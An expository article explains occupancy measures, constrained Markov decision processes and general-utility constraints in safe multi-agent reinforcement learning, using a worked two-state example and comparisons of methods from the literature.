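# Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities: Constraints on Occupancy Measures

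## Rewards, constraints and the occupancy measure

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-makers, such as vehicles or radio transmitters, can learn by trial and error to do a shared task well while keeping within limits on their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. Safety requirements usually take the form of a second total, called the cost, which must stay below a limit. This form suits a limit on energy use, but it suits some other requirements badly. For example, a patrol robot may have to spread its time evenly over the rooms of a building, or a new controller may have to behave much like an older one that engineers trust. Whether the agent meets such a requirement depends on how often it visits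 each situation over the long run, and this dependence need not be a sum of costs from individual actions.

Functions of these long-run frequencies are called *general utilities*. In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a learning method for networks of agents whose goals and safety limits are both defined by general utilities. Their method and most related work rely on a mathematical object called the occupancy measure.

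### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in one of finitely many *states*, s, and the agent chooses one of finitely many *actions*, a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The first state comes from an initial distribution ρ. The agent chooses its actions according to a *policy* π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

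A reward function r attaches a number r(s,a) to each state-action pair. Since the process never ends, a plain sum of rewards could be infinite, so the model weights later rewards less. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the *cumulative reward* of a policy is the expected value

V(r) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

Discounting can also be interpreted as a probability 1 − γ that the process stops after each step. Then γᵗ is the probability that it is still running at time t, and V(r) is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards until it stops. With γ = 0.9, the process lasts ten steps on average.

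We use a small example throughout. There are two states, 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to state 0, and action 1 always leads to state 1. The process starts in each state with probability one half, and γ = 0.9. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. The simplest policies choose action 1 with the same probability p in both states.

### The occupancy measure

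The *occupancy measure* λ of a policy is the discounted expected number of visits to each state-action pair:

λ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

It is a list of non-negative numbers, one per pair, and the numbers sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the example. Cumulative reward follows from it in two lines:

V(r) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · r(s,a)

= Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ λ(s,a) · r(s,a) = ⟨r, λ⟩.

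The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entrywise products. Cumulative reward depends on the environment's dynamics and the agent's choices only through λ, and the reward function supplies the weights on the entries of λ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same cumulative reward under every reward function. Cumulative reward is also linear in λ, so an extra visit to a state-action pair adds the same amount however many visits the pair already has.

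Often only the states matter. The *state distribution* d is the occupancy measure summed over actions and multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it sums to 1. In the stopping picture, d(s) is the probability that the process is in state s when it stops. In the example, the process stops on its first step with probability 0.1, and it is then in state 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the agent's last choice determined the state, and that choice was state 1 with probability p. Hence d(1) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9p = 0.05 + 0.9p. The cumulative reward is ten times this, 0.5 + 9p.

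Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. In the example no policy can spend all its time in state 1, because half the runs start in state 0. The exact condition is a set of linear equations, one for each state s, known as the flow equations:

Σₐ λ(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ₍ₛ′,ₐ′₎ P(s|s′,a′) · λ(s′,a′).

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side splits the same number by origin. Visits at time zero contribute ρ(s), and each later visit follows some pair (s′,a′) one step earlier, so it is discounted by one more factor of γ than that pair. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every policy's measure satisfies the equations by separating the first time step and shifting the time index of the rest.

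The converse holds too, and it matters more in practice, because it turns a solution for λ back into behaviour. Take any non-negative λ that satisfies the flow equations and set

π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σₐ′ λ(s,a′).

In each state, the agent takes each action in proportion to the weight λ gives that state-action pair. Where the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches the state, and any choice will do. This policy reproduces λ because, once π is fixed, the flow equations become a linear system in the state visits alone, which has exactly one solution for γ < 1. The state visits in λ and those produced by π both solve this system, so they are equal. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the same argument starting from a policy with memory, whose choices depend on the whole past. The recovered policy depends only on the present state and has the same occupancy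 measure, so memory gives no advantage for any goal that depends on λ alone.

Linear equations together with the condition λ ≥ 0 cut out a *convex polytope*, a region with flat faces that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Its corners come from deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, restate the relevant theorem from Eitan Altman's book on the subject: the occupancy measures of all policies are exactly the weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. The example has four deterministic policies, and its polytope is a flat quadrilateral in four dimensions:

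| Policy | λ(0,0) | λ(0,1) | λ(1,0) | λ(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always choose 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Stay put | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Switch every step | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Averaging occupancy measures differs from averaging policies. The midpoint of the first two rows is (4.75, 0.25, 0.25, 4.75), and the recovery formula turns it into a policy that stays in the current state with probability 0.95. An agent has the same measure if it tosses one coin at the start and then always chooses 0 or always chooses 1, depending on the result. Averaging the two policies instead gives an agent that tosses a coin at every step (p = 0.5), and all four entries of its measure are 2.5. A problem can therefore be convex in λ but non-convex in the policy parameters that a learning algorithm adjusts. Milosevic and Scherf name this as the main difficulty for methods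 that represent the policy with a neural network.

A warning about scale is in order here, because papers disagree on the definition. Zadorojniy and Shwartz, Milosevic and Scherf, and more recently *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put a factor 1 − γ in front of the sum, so that the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, leave the factor out. Ying and colleagues leave it out of λ and put it into d, and that is the convention from here on: λ sums to 1/(1−γ) and d sums to 1. (Names vary as well: "occupation measure" is the older term, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) has "successor measure".)

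The choice of scale only rescales cumulative rewards, but it can change the problem for nonlinear functions. One example is entropy, −Σ x ln x, the usual measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. For the policy p = 0.5, the two state probabilities give an entropy of 0.69. The unscaled visit counts, 5 and 5, give about −16 in the same expression, which is the highest value any policy in the example can reach. A requirement that entropy be at least 0.5 would therefore be easy to meet with probabilities but impossible to meet with visit counts.

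### Constraints as a linear program

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) has one cumulative reward to maximise and others that must stay within limits. Over policies this is awkward, but over occupancy measures it becomes

maximise ⟨r, λ⟩ subject to ⟨u, λ⟩ ≥ 0, the flow equations, and λ ≥ 0,

where u is a second reward function that encodes the safety requirement. Everything here is linear in λ, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. Zero on the right-hand side costs no generality. To cap a cumulative cost c at a budget b, set u = (1−γ)b − c: since λ sums to 1/(1−γ), the constant part contributes exactly b. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, now with Routledge, opens its chapter on discounted costs with this formulation. The program presupposes known transition probabilities and has one variable for every state-action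 pair. Where the probabilities are unknown or the pairs too numerous, learning methods take over, commonly with a price on each violation, the Lagrange multiplier.

An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic policy that is optimal whatever the starting state, but a constrained problem may require a randomised one. Suppose, in the example, that the discounted number of visits to state 1 may not exceed 7. "Always choose 1" exceeds this limit with 9.5, and the best deterministic policies that respect it, "stay put" and "switch", earn only 5. A policy that picks state 1 with probability p ≈ 0.72 earns the full 7. By another of Altman's theorems, which Zadorojniy and Shwartz also restate, a problem with K constraints has an optimal policy with at most K randomisations. With one constraint, the agent therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state. Here it can always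 choose 1 from state 0 and randomise only in state 1, choosing to remain there with probability about 0.60.

Engineers may dislike a controller that chooses actions at random, since its decisions are harder to account for. But *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. The linear program avoids this difficulty by also allowing randomized policies, which are the points between the corners.

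The constraint also makes the optimal policy depend on the initial state distribution. If the example always began in state 1, d(1) would be 0.1 + 0.9p, and the policy with p ≈ 0.72 would make 7.5 discounted visits and break the cap. The highest safe value of p falls to about 0.67. A guarantee about cumulative cost therefore applies to one distribution of starting states and may not hold for another. A change in the initial distribution normally requires solving the CMDP again. Tercan and Ozay derive bounds on how much the optimal value can change, so that a user can judge whether the old policy is still good enough.

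### Several agents

With n agents, each agent i has a local state sᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ. The *joint state* is the list s = (s₁, …, sₙ), the *joint action* is the list a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the next joint state depends on both. This is still a Markov decision process with an occupancy measure λ(s,a), but a very large one. If ten agents each have two local states and two actions, there are 1,024 joint states and 1,024 joint actions, so λ has more than a million entries.

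Agents that act separately also cannot use every policy of the large process. A *product policy* is one in which each agent draws its action independently, given the state:

π(a|s) = π¹(a₁|s) · π²(a₂|s) · … · πⁿ(aₙ|s).

The linear program does not enforce this form. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that solving the joint problem as one CMDP yields a distribution over joint actions, whereas the agents need one that factors into separate policies. For example, if two agents share one state and can each go left or right, "both go left" and "both go right" are product policies. The midpoint of their occupancy measures corresponds to both agents going left half the time and both going right half the time. The agents cannot do this without shared randomness, because if each independently goes left with probability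 one half, they choose different actions half the time. The occupancy measures of product policies therefore do not form a convex set in general, even though the polytope containing them is convex.

What each agent can reasonably keep track of is its own share. The *local occupancy measure* λᵢ is the discounted expected number of times that agent i is in local state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ, whatever the rest are doing. It is a marginal of the joint measure:

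λᵢ(sᵢ,aᵢ) = Σ λ(s,a), summed over the states and actions of all the other agents.

For the ten agents above, each λᵢ has four entries, so there are forty in total instead of a million. There are fewer entries because the local occupancy measures omit how the agents' behaviour is correlated. In the left-right example, the coordinated pair and the independent pair have identical local occupancy measures, since each agent goes left half the time in both cases.

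### General utilities

The step from a CMDP to a general-utility problem is short once λ is in place. Replace the two linear functions by arbitrary ones:

maximise f(λ) subject to g(λ) ≥ 0,

where λ ranges over the occupancy measures of the available policies. With f(λ) = ⟨r, λ⟩ and g(λ) = ⟨u, λ⟩ this is the CMDP again. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* takes f to be any differentiable function and follows Zhang and colleagues (2020) in the name. In the networked problem of Ying and colleagues, every agent has a private fᵢ and gᵢ, both functions of its own λᵢ.

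For a single agent, the change does not affect the flow equations, so the search still takes place on the same polytope. According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the occupancy formulation is attractive because the feasible set stays convex while the objective may be nonlinear. If f and g are both concave, meaning that neither falls below the straight line between any two points on its graph, the whole problem is convex in λ and any local optimum is a global one. Milosevic and Scherf note that without concavity, only local methods are available.

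The running example becomes a general-utility problem with one addition. The objective is still the cumulative reward for being in state 1, which is linear. The constraint is that the entropy of the state distribution,

H(d) = −d(0) ln d(0) − d(1) ln d(1),

be at least 0.5 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when it divides its time equally, so the constraint is a minimum standard of even coverage.

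| p | d(0) | d(1) | Cumulative reward | Entropy of d (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.20 |

The policy with the highest reward, p = 1, violates the constraint by a wide margin. The policy with p = 0.5 satisfies it easily but earns a little over half as much reward. Between these two, the reward rises with p while the entropy falls, so the solution is the value of p at which the entropy equals 0.5.

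## Why a nonlinear constraint cannot be written as a cumulative reward

In the example, the entropy equals 0.5 when d(1) is about 0.80, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.83 and a cumulative reward of about 8. Ordinary tools such as a better reward function, an extra cost limit, or a penalty that folds the limit into the reward cannot, in general, produce the same policy. Each fails for a different reason and needs a separate argument.

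### Replacing a nonlinear objective

Because a cumulative reward ⟨r, λ⟩ is linear in λ, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, and so at a deterministic policy. A randomised policy can be optimal too, but only through a tie. Suppose its measure λ* is a weighted average of corners λ₁, …, λₘ with positive weights w₁, …, wₘ. Then

⟨r, λ*⟩ = w₁⟨r, λ₁⟩ + … + wₘ⟨r, λₘ⟩.

If λ* is optimal, no corner has a higher reward than λ*. The average can then equal ⟨r, λ*⟩ only if every corner in it has that same reward. All these corners are therefore optimal, as is every mixture of them.

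The entropy of the four state-action probabilities (1−γ)λ(s,a) in the example, by contrast, has a single maximum, where each probability is 0.25. The policy p = 0.5 attains it. The corresponding measure is a weighted average of all four corners, with weights 0.10 on each of the two "always" policies, 0.31 on "stay put" and 0.49 on "switch every step". Any reward that makes p = 0.5 optimal therefore makes every policy optimal, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer p = 0.5.

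This is the content of a lemma that Ying and colleagues cite when they introduce general utilities. It comes from Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, where it reads, in the notation used here: there exist a Markov decision process and a convex function f for which no reward r satisfies

argmax ⟨r, λ⟩ = argmin f(λ),

with λ ranging over all occupancy measures on both sides. (Minimising a convex function is the same as maximising a concave one.) Their proof takes one sentence: every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but for some f, such as negative entropy, no deterministic policy is optimal.

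The lemma's practical implications are limited because it is only an existence claim and it requires the two sets of optimal measures to coincide exactly. If the objective is instead the entropy of the *state* distribution, "stay put" attains the maximum of 0.69 because it spends half its discounted time in each state. A reward of 1 for each step on which the agent stays where it is makes "stay put" the only optimal policy. The two optimal sets still differ, because "switch every step" and all mixtures of the two policies also maximize this entropy. But an engineer who needs only one policy with maximum state entropy could use this reward.

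That solution depends on the starting distribution. If the process always began in state 1, no deterministic policy would divide its time equally. Switching every step would come closest, with d(1) ≈ 0.526 and entropy about 0.001 nats below the maximum. The lemma does not bound the loss from using a reward, and here the loss is negligible.

The optimal measures of a reward form a face of the polytope, meaning a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional face or the whole polytope, and every face is the optimal set of some reward. A nonlinear objective therefore has an equivalent reward exactly when its maximisers form a face. The quadrilateral in the example has only nine faces: four corners, four edges and the quadrilateral itself. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines more broadly whether rewards can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern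 what an agent could have done as well as what it did.

The failure also affects the choice of algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and picks the best one. Milosevic and Scherf point out that it does not work unchanged for nonlinear utilities, because the equation it solves no longer describes the optimal policy. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* rules out standard value-based methods for the same reason and improves the policy directly.

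### Replacing a nonlinear constraint

The lemma is about maximisers, so it does not show whether a nonlinear constraint can be written as a cumulative reward. A constraint only has to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and a cumulative constraint ⟨u, λ⟩ ≥ b does this with a single flat boundary through the polytope.

In the example, entropy is at least 0.5 when d(1) lies between about 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a single cumulative constraint, ⟨u, λ⟩ ≥ b, described exactly this set. "Always choose 0" has d(1) = 0.05 and "always choose 1" has d(1) = 0.95, so ⟨u, λ⟩ must be below b at both measures. Because ⟨u, λ⟩ is linear in λ, it is also below b at their midpoint. But the midpoint has d(1) = 0.5 and the highest possible entropy, so the constraint would exclude an acceptable policy. The same argument applies whenever a mixture of two unacceptable measures is acceptable.

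This argument needs the whole polytope, and it can break down for a restricted class of policies. Consider only the policies that choose action 1 with the same probability p in both states. Their discounted number of switches between states is

λ(0,1) + λ(1,0) = 0.5 + 18p(1 − p).

Requiring at least 3 switches restricts p to between 1/6 and 5/6, almost exactly the range that the entropy constraint allows. Within this class, one cumulative constraint can replace the entropy constraint because the class traces a curve through the polytope, and a flat boundary can cut a curve twice. The two constraints are not equivalent over all policies, because "stay put" has maximum state entropy but never switches.

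The full example needs only two cumulative constraints, which require at least 2 and at most 8 discounted visits to state 1 (up to rounding). With only two states, the entropy constraint is therefore convenient but not necessary. With three states, the set of acceptable distributions can have a curved edge. Each cumulative constraint contributes at most one straight side, so no finite number of them can reproduce the curve exactly.

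However, a finite number of linear constraints may come close. Suppose the state distribution must lie within a given Euclidean distance of a target. With three states, the acceptable region is a disc. Eight evenly spaced linear constraints enclose it in an octagon whose corners exceed the permitted distance by 8%. Sixteen constraints reduce the excess to 2%, and thirty-two to 0.5%, which could be accurate enough in practice. But the number of constraints needed for a fixed relative accuracy around a ball grows exponentially with its dimension, which increases with the number of states.

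Some requirements cannot be expressed even with infinitely many linear constraints. In one of their experiments, Ying and colleagues discourage overly random behaviour by requiring the sum of the squares of an agent's discounted action counts to be at least some constant. In the two-state example, "always choose 0" and "always choose 1" both score 100, while their midpoint scores 50. A threshold of 80 therefore allows both extremes but excludes the midpoint. But any set of linear constraints that allows both extremes also allows everything between them.

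### Folding constraints into one weighted reward

Even a linear constraint cannot always be enforced by maximising an ordinary reward. A common shortcut, called scalarisation, adds the constrained quantities to the reward with fixed weights and solves the problem without constraints. In the previous section's example, which allows at most 7 discounted visits to state 1, this means subtracting a penalty μ for each visit, so that a step in state 1 earns 1 − μ. If μ is below 1, the agent always chooses state 1 and makes 9.5 visits. If μ is above 1, it always chooses state 0 and makes 0.5. At μ = 1 every policy earns zero, so no value of μ singles out policies that make exactly 7 visits.

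*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, in which an agent monitors two regions. The simplified version has three states: a base R₀ and the regions R₁ and R₂. From the base the agent must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Time is measured as a long-run average, without discounting. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each state.

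Suppose the reward gives fixed weights μ₁ and μ₂ to time in the two regions and weight 1 to time at the base. If μ₁ and μ₂ are both below 1, the best policies return to the base at every opportunity and spend half their time there, which leaves too little for the two regions together. If the larger of the two exceeds 1, the best policy is to settle in that region for good. If both equal 1, every state gives the same reward and every policy is optimal. The fair-coin policy is among the optimal policies at these weights, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove it must be in general, but the weights do not help to find it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, since a constrained problem often needs a randomised policy, which can be optimal for a weighted reward only if there is a tie.

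A nonlinear objective can remove this difficulty. In the entropy-constrained example, take the penalised objective 10·d(1) + μH(d) with μ ≈ 7.2. Because entropy is strictly concave, this objective has a single best state distribution, which is the required one with d(1) ≈ 0.80. The weight μ is fixed, but the entropy term it multiplies is still nonlinear. If the engineer replaces entropy with its linear approximation at the optimum, both states earn the same reward and the tie returns.

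### Changing the reward during learning

The title *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* may seem odd for the paper that contains the lemma. Its claim is that a *sequence* of rewards is enough. The construction starts from the fact that a convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes:

f(λ) = max over y of [ ⟨y, λ⟩ − f*(y) ], where f*(y) = max over x of [ ⟨y, x⟩ − f(x) ].

Each vector y sets the slope of a plane, and f*, the *Fenchel conjugate* of f, sets its height so that the plane just touches f from below. Minimising f over occupancy measures becomes a game in which a cost player chooses y to maximise λ·y − f*(y) and a policy player chooses the occupancy measure λ to minimise it. For a fixed y, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −y.

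The lemma shows that computing the best y once and then solving a single ordinary problem does not work in general, because several policies can be optimal for the reward −y. Zahavy and colleagues instead run the game for K rounds and return the average of the policy player's occupancy measures. In a simple version, the cost player sets y to the gradient of f at the average of all measures so far, and the policy player finds an optimal policy for reward −y.

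The following run maximises state entropy in the two-state example, starting from "always choose 1":

| Round | Reward favours | Policy | d(1) of the policy | Average d(1) so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | Always choose 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | State 0 | Always choose 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Neither | Always choose 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 4 | State 0 | Always choose 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Neither | Always choose 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

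In rounds 3 and 5 all policies tie, and the table uses an unfavourable choice. The individual policies never converge, and each has a low entropy of 0.20, but the average approaches an equal division of time. For convex f, suitable players bring the average within O(1/√K) of the optimal value.

The game thus makes standard algorithms usable again, but its guarantee covers only the average of the K policies' occupancy measures. To achieve this average, the agent can draw one of the K policies at the start of each run, which requires storing all of them. It can also compute a single policy from the averaged measure with the recovery formula, but this requires explicit occupancy measures, which are impractical in large problems. Averaging the parameters of K neural networks does not generally give a network with the averaged behaviour.

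Zahavy and colleagues prove that when the policy player uses UCRL2, an exploration algorithm, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound assumes that the cost player has low regret (a small average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) and excludes the work of estimating occupancy measures. If the learner estimates each measure from fresh data, the total rises to about 1/ε³ trajectories. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old data would close the gap between the two rates.

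If f is not convex, the game can still be played, but it gives only lower and upper bounds on the optimal value. With convex constraints, the policy player still has an ordinary reward, but the cost player's problem is harder. The best penalty for a violated constraint is infinite, so the simple gradient rule has no finite solution. Zahavy and colleagues suggest adding a third player to set the penalties, but leave the analysis of that version open.

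### Enlarging the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the weighted reward and let the weights vary while the agent operates. They add the weights to the state, so that the policy chooses an action from both the environment's state and the current weights. During training, the agent learns to maximise the weighted reward for every combination of weights. During operation, it divides time into periods and updates each weight after each period by

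μᵢ ← max{ 0, μᵢ − η · (average of rᵢ over the period − cᵢ) },

where rᵢ is the constrained reward, cᵢ its required level and η a step size. A weight rises while its requirement goes unmet and falls when the agent exceeds it. In the monitoring problem, the weight for R₁ therefore keeps a record of how far the agent has fallen behind in its visits to R₁. When the weight grows large enough, the agent goes there and stays until the record improves.

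If some policy satisfies all constraints with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and each period gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run average, then the time averages of the resulting behaviour satisfy every constraint with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the size of rᵢ − cᵢ, but this bound holds only in expectation.

In the three-state example, the rule the agent follows at any moment is deterministic and violates the requirements, and the agent meets them only by switching between rules. The weight updates must therefore continue for as long as the agent operates, and the method does not produce a fixed policy that could be deployed alone. The extra memory makes no new occupancy measures achievable, but it lets a learner that can only maximise rewards reach the right average.

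In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a 10-by-10 square. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

Other methods record the constraint's running total in the state and change the reward accordingly. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts its method with an earlier one by Sootla and colleagues, which makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds its budget and aims to satisfy the constraint in almost every run. The 2026 method instead uses the change in a smooth penalty on the running total, so the reward stays bounded and successive changes cancel when summed over time. The paper's bounds on regret and constraint violation depend on both properties.

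These methods address cumulative constraints. Adding visit counts to the state and making the reward depend on how even they are would change the entropy requirement, because this reward measures evenness within each run, while H(d) measures the evenness of the distribution across runs. The "stay put" policy has the maximum H(d) of 0.69, even though each run stays in one state and therefore has entropy zero.

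### Generating linear constraints as needed

A convex set is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it, and an algorithm can generate these half-spaces one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley et al., 2019) uses this approach to keep the expected discounted sum of a measurement vector z, taken at each step, in a convex target set C. If the measurements record which state the agent occupies, this sum is the vector of discounted state visits, so C can express an entropy requirement or a maximum distance from a target distribution.

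The APPROPO algorithm first treats the case where C is a cone, meaning that C contains every non-negative multiple of its points. The distance from a point x to C is then the maximum of ⟨y, x⟩ over vectors y of length at most 1 that satisfy ⟨y, c⟩ ≤ 0 for every c in C. Each such y defines a half-space that contains C. In every round, the algorithm solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −⟨y, z⟩, estimates the new policy's expected measurements, and shifts y towards vectors whose half-spaces the policy violates. For bounded convex sets, it adds a constant coordinate that makes the set part of a cone, with a small and controllable loss of accuracy.

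After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture of T policies. If the problem has a solution and C is a cone, the distance of the mixture from C is at most

(B/(1−γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where B bounds the length of the measurement vector, ε₀ is the error of the reinforcement learning algorithm and ε₁ is the error in estimating the measurements. Only the first term shrinks with more rounds, so a poor learner leaves a permanent violation. The algorithm also needs a way to find the nearest point of C, and it only looks for an acceptable policy. To maximise a reward as well, it must repeat the search with different minimum rewards.

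*Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) observes that earlier methods of this kind, including that of Miryoosefi and colleagues, measure Euclidean distance, so their regret grows with the square root of the number of constraints. Measuring the largest single violation instead removes this factor, which helps an engineer who approximates a curved set with many linear constraints.

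Miryoosefi and colleagues tested APPROPO on a small grid where a simulated Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. They required a discounted collision probability of at most 0.2 and a reward of at least −0.17. In a second version, they also required the distribution of visits to lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 from uniform over one triangular half of the grid, excluding rocks. The comparison method, RCPO, adjusts a weight on each cumulative constraint and cannot enforce this diversity requirement. Averaged over 25 runs, both versions of APPROPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 environment steps. The version with the diversity requirement spread its visits more widely. The vector y grew from 2 entries to 66, but this added little computation because almost all the running time went into solving the ordinary reinforcement learning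 problems.

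## What these constraints can express and what they leave unprotected

A designer can write almost any function g into a constraint g(λ) ≥ 0, but some are harder to enforce than others. If the allowed occupancy measures form a convex set and the objective is concave, every local optimum over that set is global. Learning methods use the gradient of g as a temporary reward, so the gradient's size also matters. Ying and colleagues bound the error from ignoring distant agents by a multiple of the gradient's largest entry, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a bounded gradient.

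In the table, q = (1−γ)λ is the list of state-action probabilities, and q_ref is the same list for a trusted reference policy.

| Requirement | Condition | Convex set? | Bounded gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on visits to state k | Σₐ λ(k,a) ≤ b | Yes | Yes, constant |
| Entropy floor | H(d) ≥ c | Yes | Only if no d(s) approaches 0 |
| Euclidean distance to a reference | ‖λ − λ_ref‖² ≤ D | Yes | Yes |
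| KL divergence from a reference | Σ q ln(q/q_ref) ≤ D | Yes | Only if no q(s,a) approaches 0 |
| χ² divergence from a reference | Σ q²/q_ref − 1 ≤ D | Yes | Yes, if the reference visits every pair |
| Distance to a convex safe region C | dist(λ, C)² ≤ D | Yes | Yes |
| Predictable actions | Σₐ (Σₛ λᵢ(s,a))² ≥ c | No | Yes |
| Minimum reward for agent i | ⟨rᵢ, λᵢ⟩ ≥ b | Yes | Yes, constant |
| Proportional fairness | Σᵢ ln⟨rᵢ, λᵢ⟩ ≥ c | Yes | Only if no agent's reward approaches 0 |

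### Visit caps and entropy floors

A cap on how often a state is visited is an ordinary cumulative cost constraint. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) limits the density of each state, which is the occupancy measure summed over actions. In one of its applications, electric vehicles drive around Manhattan and the density at each charging station must stay below a maximum. A cost of 1 in state k and 0 elsewhere has the cumulative value Σₐ λ(k,a), which is the density of k, so a limit on this cost is a limit on the density.

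Qin and colleagues acknowledge this but object that bounding every state separately would require a cost function and a value function for each state, and infinitely many in a continuous space. This objection concerns computation. With finitely many states, the bounds are all linear, so the occupancy measures that satisfy them form a polytope within the original one. Their algorithm avoids the extra value functions by estimating the density directly and adjusting the reward at each state with a Lagrange multiplier. The earlier *Duality between density function and value function* (2019) used density constraints to couple several Markov decision processes, but its method needed an explicit model of the dynamics.

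Entropy floors are nonlinear. The derivative of H(d) with respect to d(s) is −ln d(s) − 1, which grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero. A starting distribution ρ that gives every state a positive probability prevents this, because the flow equations keep d(s) at or above (1−γ)ρ(s). In the two-state example this lower bound is 0.05, so the derivative never exceeds ln 20 − 1 ≈ 2.0. If the process always began in state 1, "always choose 1" would give d(0) = 0 and an infinite derivative.

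The bound on the derivative remains moderate in large problems. With a million states, a uniform start and γ = 0.99, d(s) is at least 10⁻⁸ and the derivative is at most 17.4. But the convergence theorem of Ying and colleagues also requires a bound on how fast the derivative changes. That rate is 1/d(s), which can reach 10⁸, so this second bound is finite but may be too large to be useful in practice.

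Even with full support, a learner that estimates d from data can get an infinite gradient. Under "always choose 0", a run visits state 1 only if it starts there, so a batch of five runs has a 1 in 32 chance of never visiting state 1. The estimated d(1) is then zero, which makes the gradient infinite. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm keeps the gradient finite but slightly changes the constraint.

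The entropy of state-action pairs requires more, because a policy may never take some action even in a state it visits often. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) considers softmax policies with bounded parameters, which give every action a positive probability. It proves that these policies can approximate any stationary policy to within ε using parameters of size on the order of ln(|A|/ε), where |A| is the number of actions.

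### Staying close to a trusted policy

Ying and colleagues suggest limiting the distance between λ and a convex safe region C. This region may be just the occupancy measure of one policy known to be safe. The squared Euclidean distance is more convenient than the plain distance, which has a kink at the boundary of C. The squared distance has gradient 2(λ − λ_C), where λ_C is the point of C nearest to λ, and this gradient is bounded and changes smoothly.

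Wolf and colleagues use the KL divergence for the same purpose. KL and χ² compare probabilities by their ratio, so they weigh a departure from the reference by how unusual it is. The following values compare the state distributions of two policies from the running example, where p is the probability of choosing action 1:

| Reference | New policy | Euclidean distance | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
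| p = 0.5 | p = 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| p = 1 | p = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 4.26 |

The Euclidean distance is the same in both rows. The χ² divergence is five times as large in the second row, because the new policy spends half its time in state 0, where the reference spends 5%. If the reference never visits a state, any visit by the new policy makes both KL and χ² infinite.

Any such comparison of state distributions ignores how the agent moves between states. "Stay put" and "switch every step" have the same d, so the distance between them is zero in all three columns. Comparing the full state-action measures distinguishes them.

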